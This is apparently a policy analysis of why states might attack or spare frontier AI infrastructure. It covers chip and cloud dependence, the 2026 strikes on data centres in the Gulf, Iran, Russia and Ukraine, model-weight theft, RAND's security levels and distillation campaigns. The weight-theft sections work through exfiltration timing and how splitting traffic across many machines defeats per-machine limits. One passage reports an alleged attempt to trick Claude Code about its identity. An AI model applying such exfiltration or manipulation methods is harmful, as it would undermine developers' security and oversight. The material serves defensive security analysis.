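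China's need for Nvidia chips gives it little reason to spare an American cluster. The chips China already has would keep running after an attack, and Nvidia would keep making more. The victim's orders for replacements might make other buyers wait longer. King counts roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, and Colossus 2, the largest site, has less than a tenth of that capacity. Replacing even that site's chips would strain supply for a while, but China already has trouble buying them.

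American and Chinese AI developers both depend on chips made by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It makes most of the advanced AI chips designed by Nvidia and the other leading American firms, so the American chips that Chinese developers rent or smuggle mostly come from Taiwan as well. TSMC also makes the processors in phones by the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. Even chips that count as Chinese may have been made by TSMC. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor inside one of Huawei's AI chips, although Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since American restrictions took effect in 2020.

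Destroying TSMC's advanced plants would deprive American and Chinese developers of their next chips, probably for years, since nobody else could quickly replace that output. It would not interrupt training runs already under way. The American rules of November 2026 have reduced China's share of the loss. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt some Chinese orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean denser and generally faster circuits) unless the customers obtain US licences. Most Chinese designers would have to use TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometre processes.

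### How far an outage spreads

An accidental outage at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 showed how far the failure of a shared cloud can spread. The fault was in the company's northern Virginia region, but it disrupted banks, logistics companies and government services, and customers of several British banks had trouble reaching their accounts. Amazon traced it to two automated processes for maintaining internet addresses, which interfered with each other and left the address of a widely used database blank. Many of Amazon's other services in the region relied on that database, so they failed too, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

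The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* attributes more than 6.5 million website outages to the fault but gives no source. The number probably counts complaints to Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, and thousands of people may complain about the same website. Amazon reported that virtual servers started before the fault stayed healthy, while new ones often failed to start. A training run already under way could therefore have continued while a bank was offline, provided it didn't need the affected services. An attacker who wanted to stop training would gain little from causing this kind of outage, and could attack a training cluster without causing one.

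The direct cost to China of an outage in Virginia would be small. Chinese businesses mostly use domestic clouds, and Amazon and Microsoft offer their services inside China through local partners, on systems separate from their global ones. The indirect cost would come through trade, and trade figures give a rough ceiling. In 2024, the United States imported about $440 billion of goods from China, or $1.2 billion a day, while China's economy produced about $50 billion a day. An outage that cancelled all of those sales for a day would cost China little more than 2% of that day's output, and in practice most buyers would order later. An outage that stopped payments or shipping for several weeks would be far more serious and might persuade the Chinese government to hold back, but an attack on one cluster would not cause that much disruption unless it spread.

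Malicious code can spread well beyond its target. In June 2017, hackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes, and sent out malware disguised as an update. The malware, known as NotPetya, spread between computers on its own by exploiting flaws in Windows and collecting passwords. It looked like a demand for ransom, but victims had no working way to recover their files. It also spread from international companies' offices in Ukraine to their global networks. The Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck each lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

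The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya attack, an accusation Moscow denied. NotPetya also reached Russia, where the state-controlled oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz reported attacks on their systems. If the accusation is correct, the attackers either did not foresee the harm to Russian firms or accepted it. Rosneft said it had switched to a backup system and kept producing oil, so the harm to Russia may have been too small to matter to the planners. Dependence on common software did not prevent the attack.

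Even an attacker who writes no self-spreading code may misjudge how far the damage will go. ASPI's digest describes an incident in November 2026 at a remote American aviation facility. While a contractor was replacing old copper lines there, a router began flooding others with data, which halted departures nationwide. Officials found no evidence of a cyberattack. The failure surprised the people who run the network, and a foreign planner would know it less well than they do.

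### China, Russia and North Korea compared

The table shows what each state could lose at the three layers.

| Attacker | Cloud | Chips | Wider economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rents substantial capacity, mostly in Malaysia and Indonesia; new US rules may cut it sharply | Relies on foreign-designed chips for much of its capacity and on TSMC for many phone processors | Trades heavily with the United States; a long, widespread outage would hurt |
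| Russia | Little documented renting by AI developers | Relies on imported chips, often through third countries because of sanctions | Trades little with the United States; its firms are still exposed to malware that spreads |
| North Korea | No well-documented renting for AI training | Has no advanced chip industry and must get restricted chips covertly | Almost no American trade; exposed mainly through China |

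The entries for Russia and North Korea are based on information about sanctions and trade, because neither country's AI chips have been counted in a way comparable to China's. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that US restrictions on renting AI chips cover both countries, but the restrictions show only what Washington wants to prevent.

Neither state would lose much if an American training cluster failed. They would probably also gain less than China would, since neither has a developer close enough to the frontier to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic during the delay. North Korea has an unusual stake in the wider economy, because its hackers steal cryptocurrency and its citizens secretly take remote jobs at foreign companies. Both activities depend on working networks and solvent victims, but not on any particular training run.

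### The cluster is the least protected target

Dependence gives a state such as China better reasons to spare a shared cloud or TSMC's factories than a training cluster. Banks, shippers and perhaps its own developers use the shared cloud, and the factories supply chips that both sides want. A dedicated cluster in the United States mainly serves its American tenant. Of the three targets, attacking the cluster would therefore harm the attacker least, which weakens the argument that dependence explains restraint toward training clusters.

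A defender of the argument could reply that a dedicated cluster is less isolated than it looks. Clusters in Indiana and Johor use many of the same chips, drivers and open-source programs, so code written to disable one might reach the other, as NotPetya reached Rosneft. Chinese developers also use distillation to copy American models, so if China wrecked an American training run, it would deprive its own companies of a better model to copy. ASPI's digest cites a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that distillation had become mainstream in industry, with Beijing's encouragement.

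The reply is partly convincing for malware that spreads by itself. It is much less convincing for an intruder who uses a stolen password to delete one developer's checkpoints, or who changes the cooling settings at one site. Stuxnet infected many computers outside Iran's nuclear programme, but it was built to damage only equipment arranged like its target centrifuges. Chinese developers would lose a model to copy, but not immediately, since they could keep using the American models already in service.

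TSMC's factories are better protected, but perhaps not for long. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement of American controls would widen the United States' lead over China in computing capacity in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. If China could no longer get advanced chips from TSMC, destroying the factories would mainly hurt China's phone makers, while the United States would lose its means of extending that lead. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, lags well behind TSMC but would still be producing chips. If Beijing cared more about the gap than about its own losses, it could then see an advantage in the damage. Something else, such as fear of a war over Taiwan, would have to restrain it.

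## What the 2026 attacks on data centres show about restraint

In 2026, governments struck data centres openly in two wars. Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine hit each other's, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of hitting two in Tehran. There is no public evidence that any of these sites was being used to train a frontier model. The attacks still matter for the argument about restraint, because they show that some states will attack data centres when they have little reason not to.

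### Iran and the Gulf

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026) calls this the first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. According to Mint (2026), the strikes damaged equipment, cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Iran says it targeted all three because they hosted American military work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens Nvidia, Microsoft, other tech companies with strikes*. But Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone.

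On 11 March, a missile hit a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. The bank blamed Israel and the United States in a notice relayed by the Persian-language site Gooya. Iranian state media said at least one employee on duty died. Technicians were reportedly working in the building that night because of earlier cyber disruption. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* says the site held salary data for Iran's army and its Revolutionary Guards, and that the strike interrupted their pay. The same day, a news outlet linked to the Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates, including sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

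Iran carried out some of its threats. In early April it struck Amazon in Bahrain again and claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, says the Dubai attack came a few hours after American forces struck a bridge near Tehran.

On 6 April, a strike damaged the data centre of Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading engineering school. The data centre supports the country's AI platform, according to Iranian state media cited in The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Israel had said that it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian universities, but Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning* notes that neither Israel nor the United States gave an official reason for hitting such institutions. The university believes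 that its AI work was the target. Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) relays similar reports, which link the computers to defence research. If these accounts are right, this is the one attack of 2026 that may have been meant to set back a rival's AI, although Iran was far behind the frontier.

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but the fighting resumed. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify the claim at the time; Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, later cited satellite images showing extensive damage. Iran's stated reasons were Amazon's work for American military intelligence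 and, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026), an American attack on the site of a nuclear power plant. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so the missiles can't have interrupted much computing. Iran more likely meant them as punishment, or as a warning to other companies.

Iran never carried out its threat against Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates whose partners include OpenAI. Of the targets Iran threatened, Stargate was the most closely connected to a frontier AI developer. Iran had no obvious stake in the site, so shared dependence is a poor explanation for why it did not attack. Iran may have doubted that it could get through the air defences, or feared the American response. It may also have found the threat more useful than an attack. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets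 in warfare's AI era* (2026) observes that data centres can be "held hostage", and Iran would have lost that leverage by destroying the site.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres in September. The Russian technology site CNews lists De Novo, New-Telco and United DC among the first targets, followed late in the month by sites of the telephone companies Vodafone and Omega Telecom, all reportedly in Kyiv or used for national communications. Russia hit a UkrSibbank data centre in early October, and its drones struck one in Dnipro on 2 December. The Russian defence ministry justified each strike in similar terms, saying the sites processed intelligence or carried communications for Ukraine's armed forces and security services. One strike in Kyiv killed four people and cut off the internet for 100,000 households, according to TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated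 overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026).

Ukraine responded with drone strikes in October. The table lists the five described in Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report. Yandex is roughly Russia's Google, Sberbank is its largest bank, and VKontakte is its equivalent of Facebook.

| Date | Place | Owner | What was there, or what failed |
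|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex | Two of the company's three supercomputers |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Parts of Russia's largest data centre went offline |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | The site went offline |
| 14 October | Balakovo | Sberbank | A data centre and AI hub; the bank said operations continued |
| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte | About a third of one network's usual addresses stopped answering |

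Payments, taxi bookings and food deliveries failed in many places. In *The Internet Brief #1*, João of IPinfo, a company that collects data on internet addresses, measured the damage from outside by checking which addresses still responded. He found that the share of Yandex Cloud addresses responding had fallen to about 30% of normal. The Ukrainian website LB.ua counts six data centres hit in October, out of 12 large ones belonging to the three companies.

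Ukraine wanted to disrupt Russian military planning and communications, and to retaliate for the attacks on its own data centres. The Armenian site Mitk cites an anonymous senior official familiar with the operation, who said Ukraine wanted to show Russia that it could do the same.

The Yandex sites are the clearest case of damage to AI hardware. Mint reports that they held all three of the company's supercomputers, which used Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Internet Protection Society, an activist group, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia far behind in the AI race. Russia was already far behind, though the strikes may have set it back further. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts the Kaluga site at 63 megawatts, about a twentieth of the estimated power of Colossus 2. Most of the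 site probably served ordinary cloud customers. Oleg Shakirov, a researcher on cyber policy, told Mitk that nobody really knows how bad the damage is.

### What a developer loses with a site

Amazon said in September that, after the Gulf strikes, it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to resources and data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. A zone is one or more data centres that should keep running if a neighbouring zone fails. Amazon tells customers to spread their work across zones for this reason, but the damage in Bahrain affected more than one zone and, Amazon said, "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand." Most customers avoided these losses because they had moved to other regions between the first strike in March and the second in April, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*,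 a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Amazon said it had exhausted every option to recover what customers had left behind.

Yandex made a similar mistake. It had practised for the loss of one of its six data centres, but Ukraine hit three in four days. The Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost had prepared better. When a Russian strike destroyed its Kyiv data centre on 23 September, only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Interfax-Ukraine published the story, translated from *Scientific American*.

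An AI developer could protect its checkpoints in the same way, since a checkpoint of a few terabytes is small enough to copy regularly to another continent. But the developer would also need somewhere to continue the run, and training is much harder to move than a website. Mint points out that smaller facilities spread around a country cannot replace the large clusters that advanced training requires.

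Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training run needs 90 days on a particular cluster, and an attack destroys the cluster on day 60, six hours after the developer copied a checkpoint elsewhere. The developer loses six hours of computation. If it finds a cluster half as fast, the remaining 30 days of work will take 60, and the model will be at least a month late. If every suitable cluster is busy, the delay lasts until somebody gives one up or builds another. If the only checkpoints were in the destroyed building, the developer also loses the 60 days of training.

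A rich developer might pay another company to give up machines, if any are available. Russian firms had few options after the October strikes. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) cites industry estimates that customers already occupied nearly 90% of the country's cloud capacity, and that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts to spare. President Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for Russian information services and hand it over within 24 hours if the government asks. Sanctions make replacement chips slow and expensive to obtain.

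The United States has far more machines and can buy more, but replacing one of its largest sites would still be a major project. *When data centres become targets* (Jabbour, 2026) cites an average American construction cost of $11.7 million per megawatt. At that price, rebuilding a site the size of New Carlisle would cost about $12 billion, not counting the chips.

Storing checkpoints in several countries conflicts with RAND's advice to keep few copies, so developers that worry mainly about spies may be less prepared for missiles, and vice versa. A developer could encrypt the distant copies and store the keys elsewhere, but an attacker who obtained both would have the model.

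### Two readings of the attacks

The attacks can be read as support for entanglement, which implies that attacks should come from states with little to lose from them, as these did. Iran did not rely on Amazon's machines in Bahrain, and Russia did not rely on Ukrainian hosting companies. Ukraine keeps much of its data on Amazon's cloud and on servers in allied countries, so it could hit Yandex without hurting itself.

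But the attackers were also at war, which is a simpler explanation. The table separates the two conditions and counts only physical attacks on data centres.

| | Attacker depends little on the target | Attacker depends heavily on the target |
|---|---|---|
| **At war** | Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked, as did whoever struck Tehran | No case |
| **At peace** | No known attack by Iran before the war, or by Russia or North Korea on American sites | No known attack by the United States or China on the other |

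Iran depended on Amazon as little in January as in March, but it attacked only after the war began. North Korea hardly depends on American data centres and has not bombed any. Low dependence alone therefore isn't enough to produce an attack. These cases don't show whether high dependence can prevent one, because the top right cell is empty.

Iran's case is also more complicated than the table suggests. Iran did not need the computers in the Emirates, but it had a lot to lose from a break with the country, which was among its largest trading partners before the war. However, Iran was under heavy bombardment, and its leaders, like Japan's in 1941, may have feared something worse than lost trade.

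The other reading is that whatever protects data centres in peacetime stops protecting them when war begins. Iran attacked them within a day of the war's start. Once a government is under attack, further retaliation deters it less, and it no longer needs to hide its identity. In the earlier formula, the additional R is smaller, so even a state with a substantial D might attack.

The war in Ukraine fits this reading less well. Russia invaded in February 2022, but the two sides mostly bombed other targets until they began their campaigns against data centres in September and October 2026. Neither side's dependence on the other's computers changed much that autumn, so something else must explain the timing. Perhaps both had more valuable targets, or too few long-range drones. Ukraine may also have held back until Russia struck first, partly because it feared retaliation or wanted to be seen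 as answering rather than escalating. Russia began its attacks even though Ukraine could retaliate, and Ukraine's October strikes did not stop it from attacking Dnipro in December.

War therefore makes attacks on data centres much more likely, but not automatic. The implications for the United States and China are less clear. Ukraine's drones could reach Kaluga and Iran's could reach Bahrain, but neither kind could fly from China to Indiana. China would have to use long-range missiles, agents in the country or a cyber operation, and openly bombing the American mainland would risk nuclear war. In a conflict over Taiwan, both governments might fight at sea and leave each other's territory alone. The risk of escalation might also make a disguised cyberattack on a training cluster more attractive than a missile. The 2026 strikes provide almost no evidence about that choice, because the attackers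 mostly announced what they had done.

The strikes are already changing where companies put their computers. The Emirates are considering dispersed and underground facilities for a major AI project. Some Russian companies are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, and a few have reportedly begun to move work there. To reach Russian data in Kazakhstan, Ukraine would have to attack a country outside the war. That might well deter Ukraine, which needs foreign support, although a similar prospect did not stop Iran from striking American companies in the Gulf.

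## Theft of model weights, and copying through a model's outputs

If a Chinese intelligence agency secretly copied the weights of an American model, the model would keep serving customers, the training cluster would keep running, the cloud company would keep its tenants, and TSMC would keep making chips. The harm to China through shared dependence (D in the earlier formula) would be close to zero, so entanglement gives China almost no reason to refrain, no matter how many machines Chinese companies rent from American firms.

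D may be slightly above zero, because a developer that discovers a theft can tighten its security without knowing who the thief was. It might close accounts, give fewer employees access or move its next model to isolated machines, which would make theft harder for every spy. A state that expects only one good chance may therefore wait until the developer has a model that is really worth stealing.

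### What stolen weights are worth

The thief needs chips to run the model. If the model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes one byte, the weights fill a terabyte. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold one copy, though a thief would probably use two standard servers with eight chips each. Any serious intelligence agency could get those. The 2,300 or so chips that the start-up INF Tech used in Indonesia could run well over a hundred copies.

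Selling the stolen model to the public would be much harder. The thief would need chips for millions of customers and would have to compete on price with the company that trained the model, which probably has more chips and runs them more cheaply. That company might also recognise its model, since a developer can train a model to respond oddly to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on any service it suspects. These problems matter little to a state that wants the model for its own hackers, analysts or weapons designers, who would use it secretly and in modest amounts.

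Stolen weights also go out of date. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an undated opinion article, cites expert estimates that China was then seven to ten months behind the United States in AI. If the gap is eight months and both countries keep advancing at the same pace, a model stolen on the day of its release will be better than China's own models for about eight months.

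The same article argues that a thief would gain more from stealing a model the developer has not released, which may still be in testing or kept for the developer's own research. The thief would gain extra months and perhaps abilities that the public never sees. The article adds that Chinese developers could get around part of the American export controls by using a stolen model to train smaller ones, which need fewer chips. This is plausible, but the article is arguing for more government help for AI companies and does not estimate how much time a thief would gain.

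A stolen model can have a lasting benefit if it speeds up the thief's own research. For example, if a model made Chinese researchers 20% more productive for the eight months before it became obsolete, they would do about 1.6 months of extra work. If it doubled their productivity, they would do eight months of extra work. The value of theft therefore depends heavily on how much AI models help to build their successors.

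Someone who steals a model's weights can learn much about its design but little about how the developer prepared the data, which experiments failed, or how it plans to train the next model. Parts of this know-how are in source code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to its 2024 report on weights, lists 44 methods of attack and concludes that know-how is far harder to contain than weights, which a developer can at least gather in one place.

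A state that wants to keep up with a rival for years might therefore do better to recruit a well-informed researcher than to steal model weights. It might also get both weights and know-how from one intrusion, since an intruder who reaches the weights has probably had a chance to read the training code. But know-how about large training runs is of limited use without a large cluster, so a shortage of chips restricts the use of stolen know-how more than the use of a finished model.

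### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses terms from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, security companies and AI developers, and listed 38 ways an attacker might get closer to a model's weights. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each class.

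| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and crude untargeted attacks (OC1) | Multifactor login; ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on employees' own devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
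| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers; eight independent layers |

The same state can carry out operations in both of RAND's top two classes, OC4 and OC5. OC4 covers operations that a leading cyber power can carry out more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers the handful it cares about most. A developer's security might therefore be good enough when its models are one target among many, but become inadequate if a foreign leader makes them one of their state's top priorities.

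Security against criminals is also poor preparation for some state attacks. RAND found eight attack methods that are probably beyond the first three classes of attacker but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that had planned only for criminals might have no defence against any of them.

The levels rest on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to reduce the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. RAND's feasibility scores assume an average technology company with SL1 security, so they are not estimates of the chance that China or Russia could steal weights from a particular AI developer.

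Confidential computing had broad support as a way to protect model weights. It keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read the weights while the model is running. In mid-2024, RAND considered this feasible in the near term but not yet ready for general use.

It is harder to find out where developers stand in 2026. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that nobody states this publicly and that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. Any frontier developer that stores weights this way falls short of SL2 on that point. Companies' silence is understandable, because a list of missing protections would help attackers.

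Other recent work suggests that the top level is still a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, takes the term from RAND and offers a first version of requirements for AI data centres. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to reach that level. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important tasks in the field, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from several of the recommendations. But RAND had reached a similar view of the missing protections two years earlier.

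### Limits on outgoing data

Because the weights are large, a slow enough connection to the outside world gives a defender time to respond. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table gives the time at slower speeds.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy a trillion parameters at one byte each |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
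| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

At the fastest of these speeds, a thief could finish overnight, before anyone looked into an alarm. At the slowest, the theft would take three months, and the developer's security staff could stop it at any point. Even a thief who escaped notice would lose much of the benefit. If the stolen model would have stayed ahead of the thief's own for eight months, more than a third of that time would pass before the copy was complete.

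A thief can speed this up by storing each parameter in half a byte, which cuts the time from 93 days to 46 but usually makes the model somewhat worse. It is a more serious problem if the limit applies only to each machine separately, because an intruder who controlled 1,000 machines, each limited to 1 megabit a second, could send a different part of the file from each one and finish in 2.2 hours. The developer therefore also has to limit the total amount of data leaving the protected area.

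This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate customers, while others thought them ineffective and very costly. The supporters have a good case for a service that sends only text, because one megabit a second carries roughly 20,000 English words, at about six bytes a word. But a service with many millions of customers needs much more than that, and images and video need more still. The more outgoing data a developer allows in total, the less the limit delays a theft.

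RAND recommends enforcing the limits in hardware from SL4 upwards, because an intruder with an administrator's password could switch off a software limit. But hardware limits on a network don't stop an employee from carrying data out on a portable drive, which can easily hold a terabyte. At SL5, even people with approved access should be unable to carry large amounts of data out of the room.

### What investigators and governments have established

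A criminal conviction is the strongest public evidence of theft, because prosecutors have to present their case and the defence can challenge it. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

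Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions in August, less than seven months after the verdict. He cited a lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven theft convictions stand, and the Justice Department is appealing the decision.

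Ding worked at Google and did not need to break into its network. For about a year from May 2022, he copied files from it to his personal cloud account. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says the files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. It does not list model weights among them. Ding had meanwhile founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document said the company only needed to copy and improve on Google's platform.

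Ding did approach the Chinese state in late 2023, when he applied to a government-backed programme in Shanghai that recruits experts from abroad. But the judge was considering what Ding had known or intended while he was copying the files, between May 2022 and April 2023, and a later application is weak evidence of that. Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison.

The State Department went further than the court on 19 October by imposing sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It did not need a jury verdict to do so. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that Chinese progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm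 in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan.

The case therefore proves that an employee can steal the design of a training cluster, and that this one hoped to use it in China. It does not, so far, prove that the Chinese government asked for the theft or received the files. If the government did receive them, they would help it plan an attack on a cluster as well as build one.

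Intrusions that become public without a trial are weaker evidence, especially about who was responsible. In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how the company designs its AI, according to The Cipher Brief. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and that the company's executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The breach shows that an outsider could learn secrets from staff conversations, but it is not evidence of state espionage.

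Weights have also leaked. RAND counts at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak appears to have involved a state.

Much of the evidence for more serious operations comes from unnamed sources. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, though they were talking about state hacking in general. A 2025 report on data centres by the consultancy Gladstone AI relies heavily on unnamed insiders. Such sources may well know more than anyone who speaks openly, but outsiders cannot check what they say.

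China has also accused the US. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said the US National Security Agency (NSA) had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry said the NSA had exploited flaws in a foreign phone brand's messaging service in 2022 to steal information from employees' phones. The ministry also said the intruders had used stolen credentials to enter the centre's servers and install hidden tools. Fox News' *Trump says he's 'not looking to destroy China' amid tariff feud* reports that the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the accusation.

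The accusation deserves the same caution as American accusations against Volt Typhoon, since in both cases a government is describing an adversary's secret operation. The time centre is also a state body and has nothing to do with training AI. There is better evidence that the United States spied on Huawei, a Chinese company now important to AI. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which newspapers published in 2014, describe how the NSA got into the company's servers. Huawei then mainly made telecommunications equipment, and the documents contain nothing about AI models.

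No court, government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. A developer whose weights are copied still has the originals, so it may not notice, and RAND points out that the most capable intruders often go undiscovered for years. A developer that did notice might prefer not to disclose the theft.

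The public record contains no confirmed case of a state stealing model weights, the most valuable target for theft, or wrecking a frontier training cluster. The claim that rivals spy on each other's AI but spare the machines therefore rests more on theory than on documented attacks on AI developers. There are still strong reasons to expect theft, and both countries certainly spy on each other.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

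Distillation, the form of copying that companies and governments have described in most detail, requires no theft of weights. A developer sends another company's model many questions or tasks and collects the answers, along with any intermediate reasoning the service reveals. The developer then discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest.

Distillation produces a new model with different weights. It may be much weaker than the original on anything its training questions did not cover, and whoever trains it still needs chips, a model of their own to start from and people who know how to train it. A thief who has the weights can run the original without doing any training. But distillation doesn't involve taking out a terabyte of data, which security staff might notice. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice becomes contentious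 when a company distils another's model in breach of its terms of use.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI model development.

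American developers do not offer their services in China, so the companies allegedly reached them through intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams and used software that switched to another route when a developer blocked one. The agencies say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

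On the Chinese government's role, the agencies say only that the extraction took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered, paid for or organised the campaigns, since a government can know what its companies are doing and merely tolerate it. The Reuters review of Chinese documents mentioned earlier found some official encouragement of distillation, but encouraging a common technique is different from directing an operation against a particular American company.

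At least one detail in the advisory is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which may explain some of the other entries, but it could hardly have copied GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. The discrepancy could be due to careless drafting and doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to treat every item in the advisory as established.

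In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude that it considered part of distillation campaigns. In September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two totals may cover different companies or lengths of time, so they do not show a ninefold increase.

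The Alibaba traffic allegedly peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent. If all 3,500 were active at the peak, each averaged about 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. American agencies recommend watching for constant use without a human pattern of rest, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic can see its own traffic better than anyone else, but it competes with Alibaba, and linking an account to a company requires judgment.

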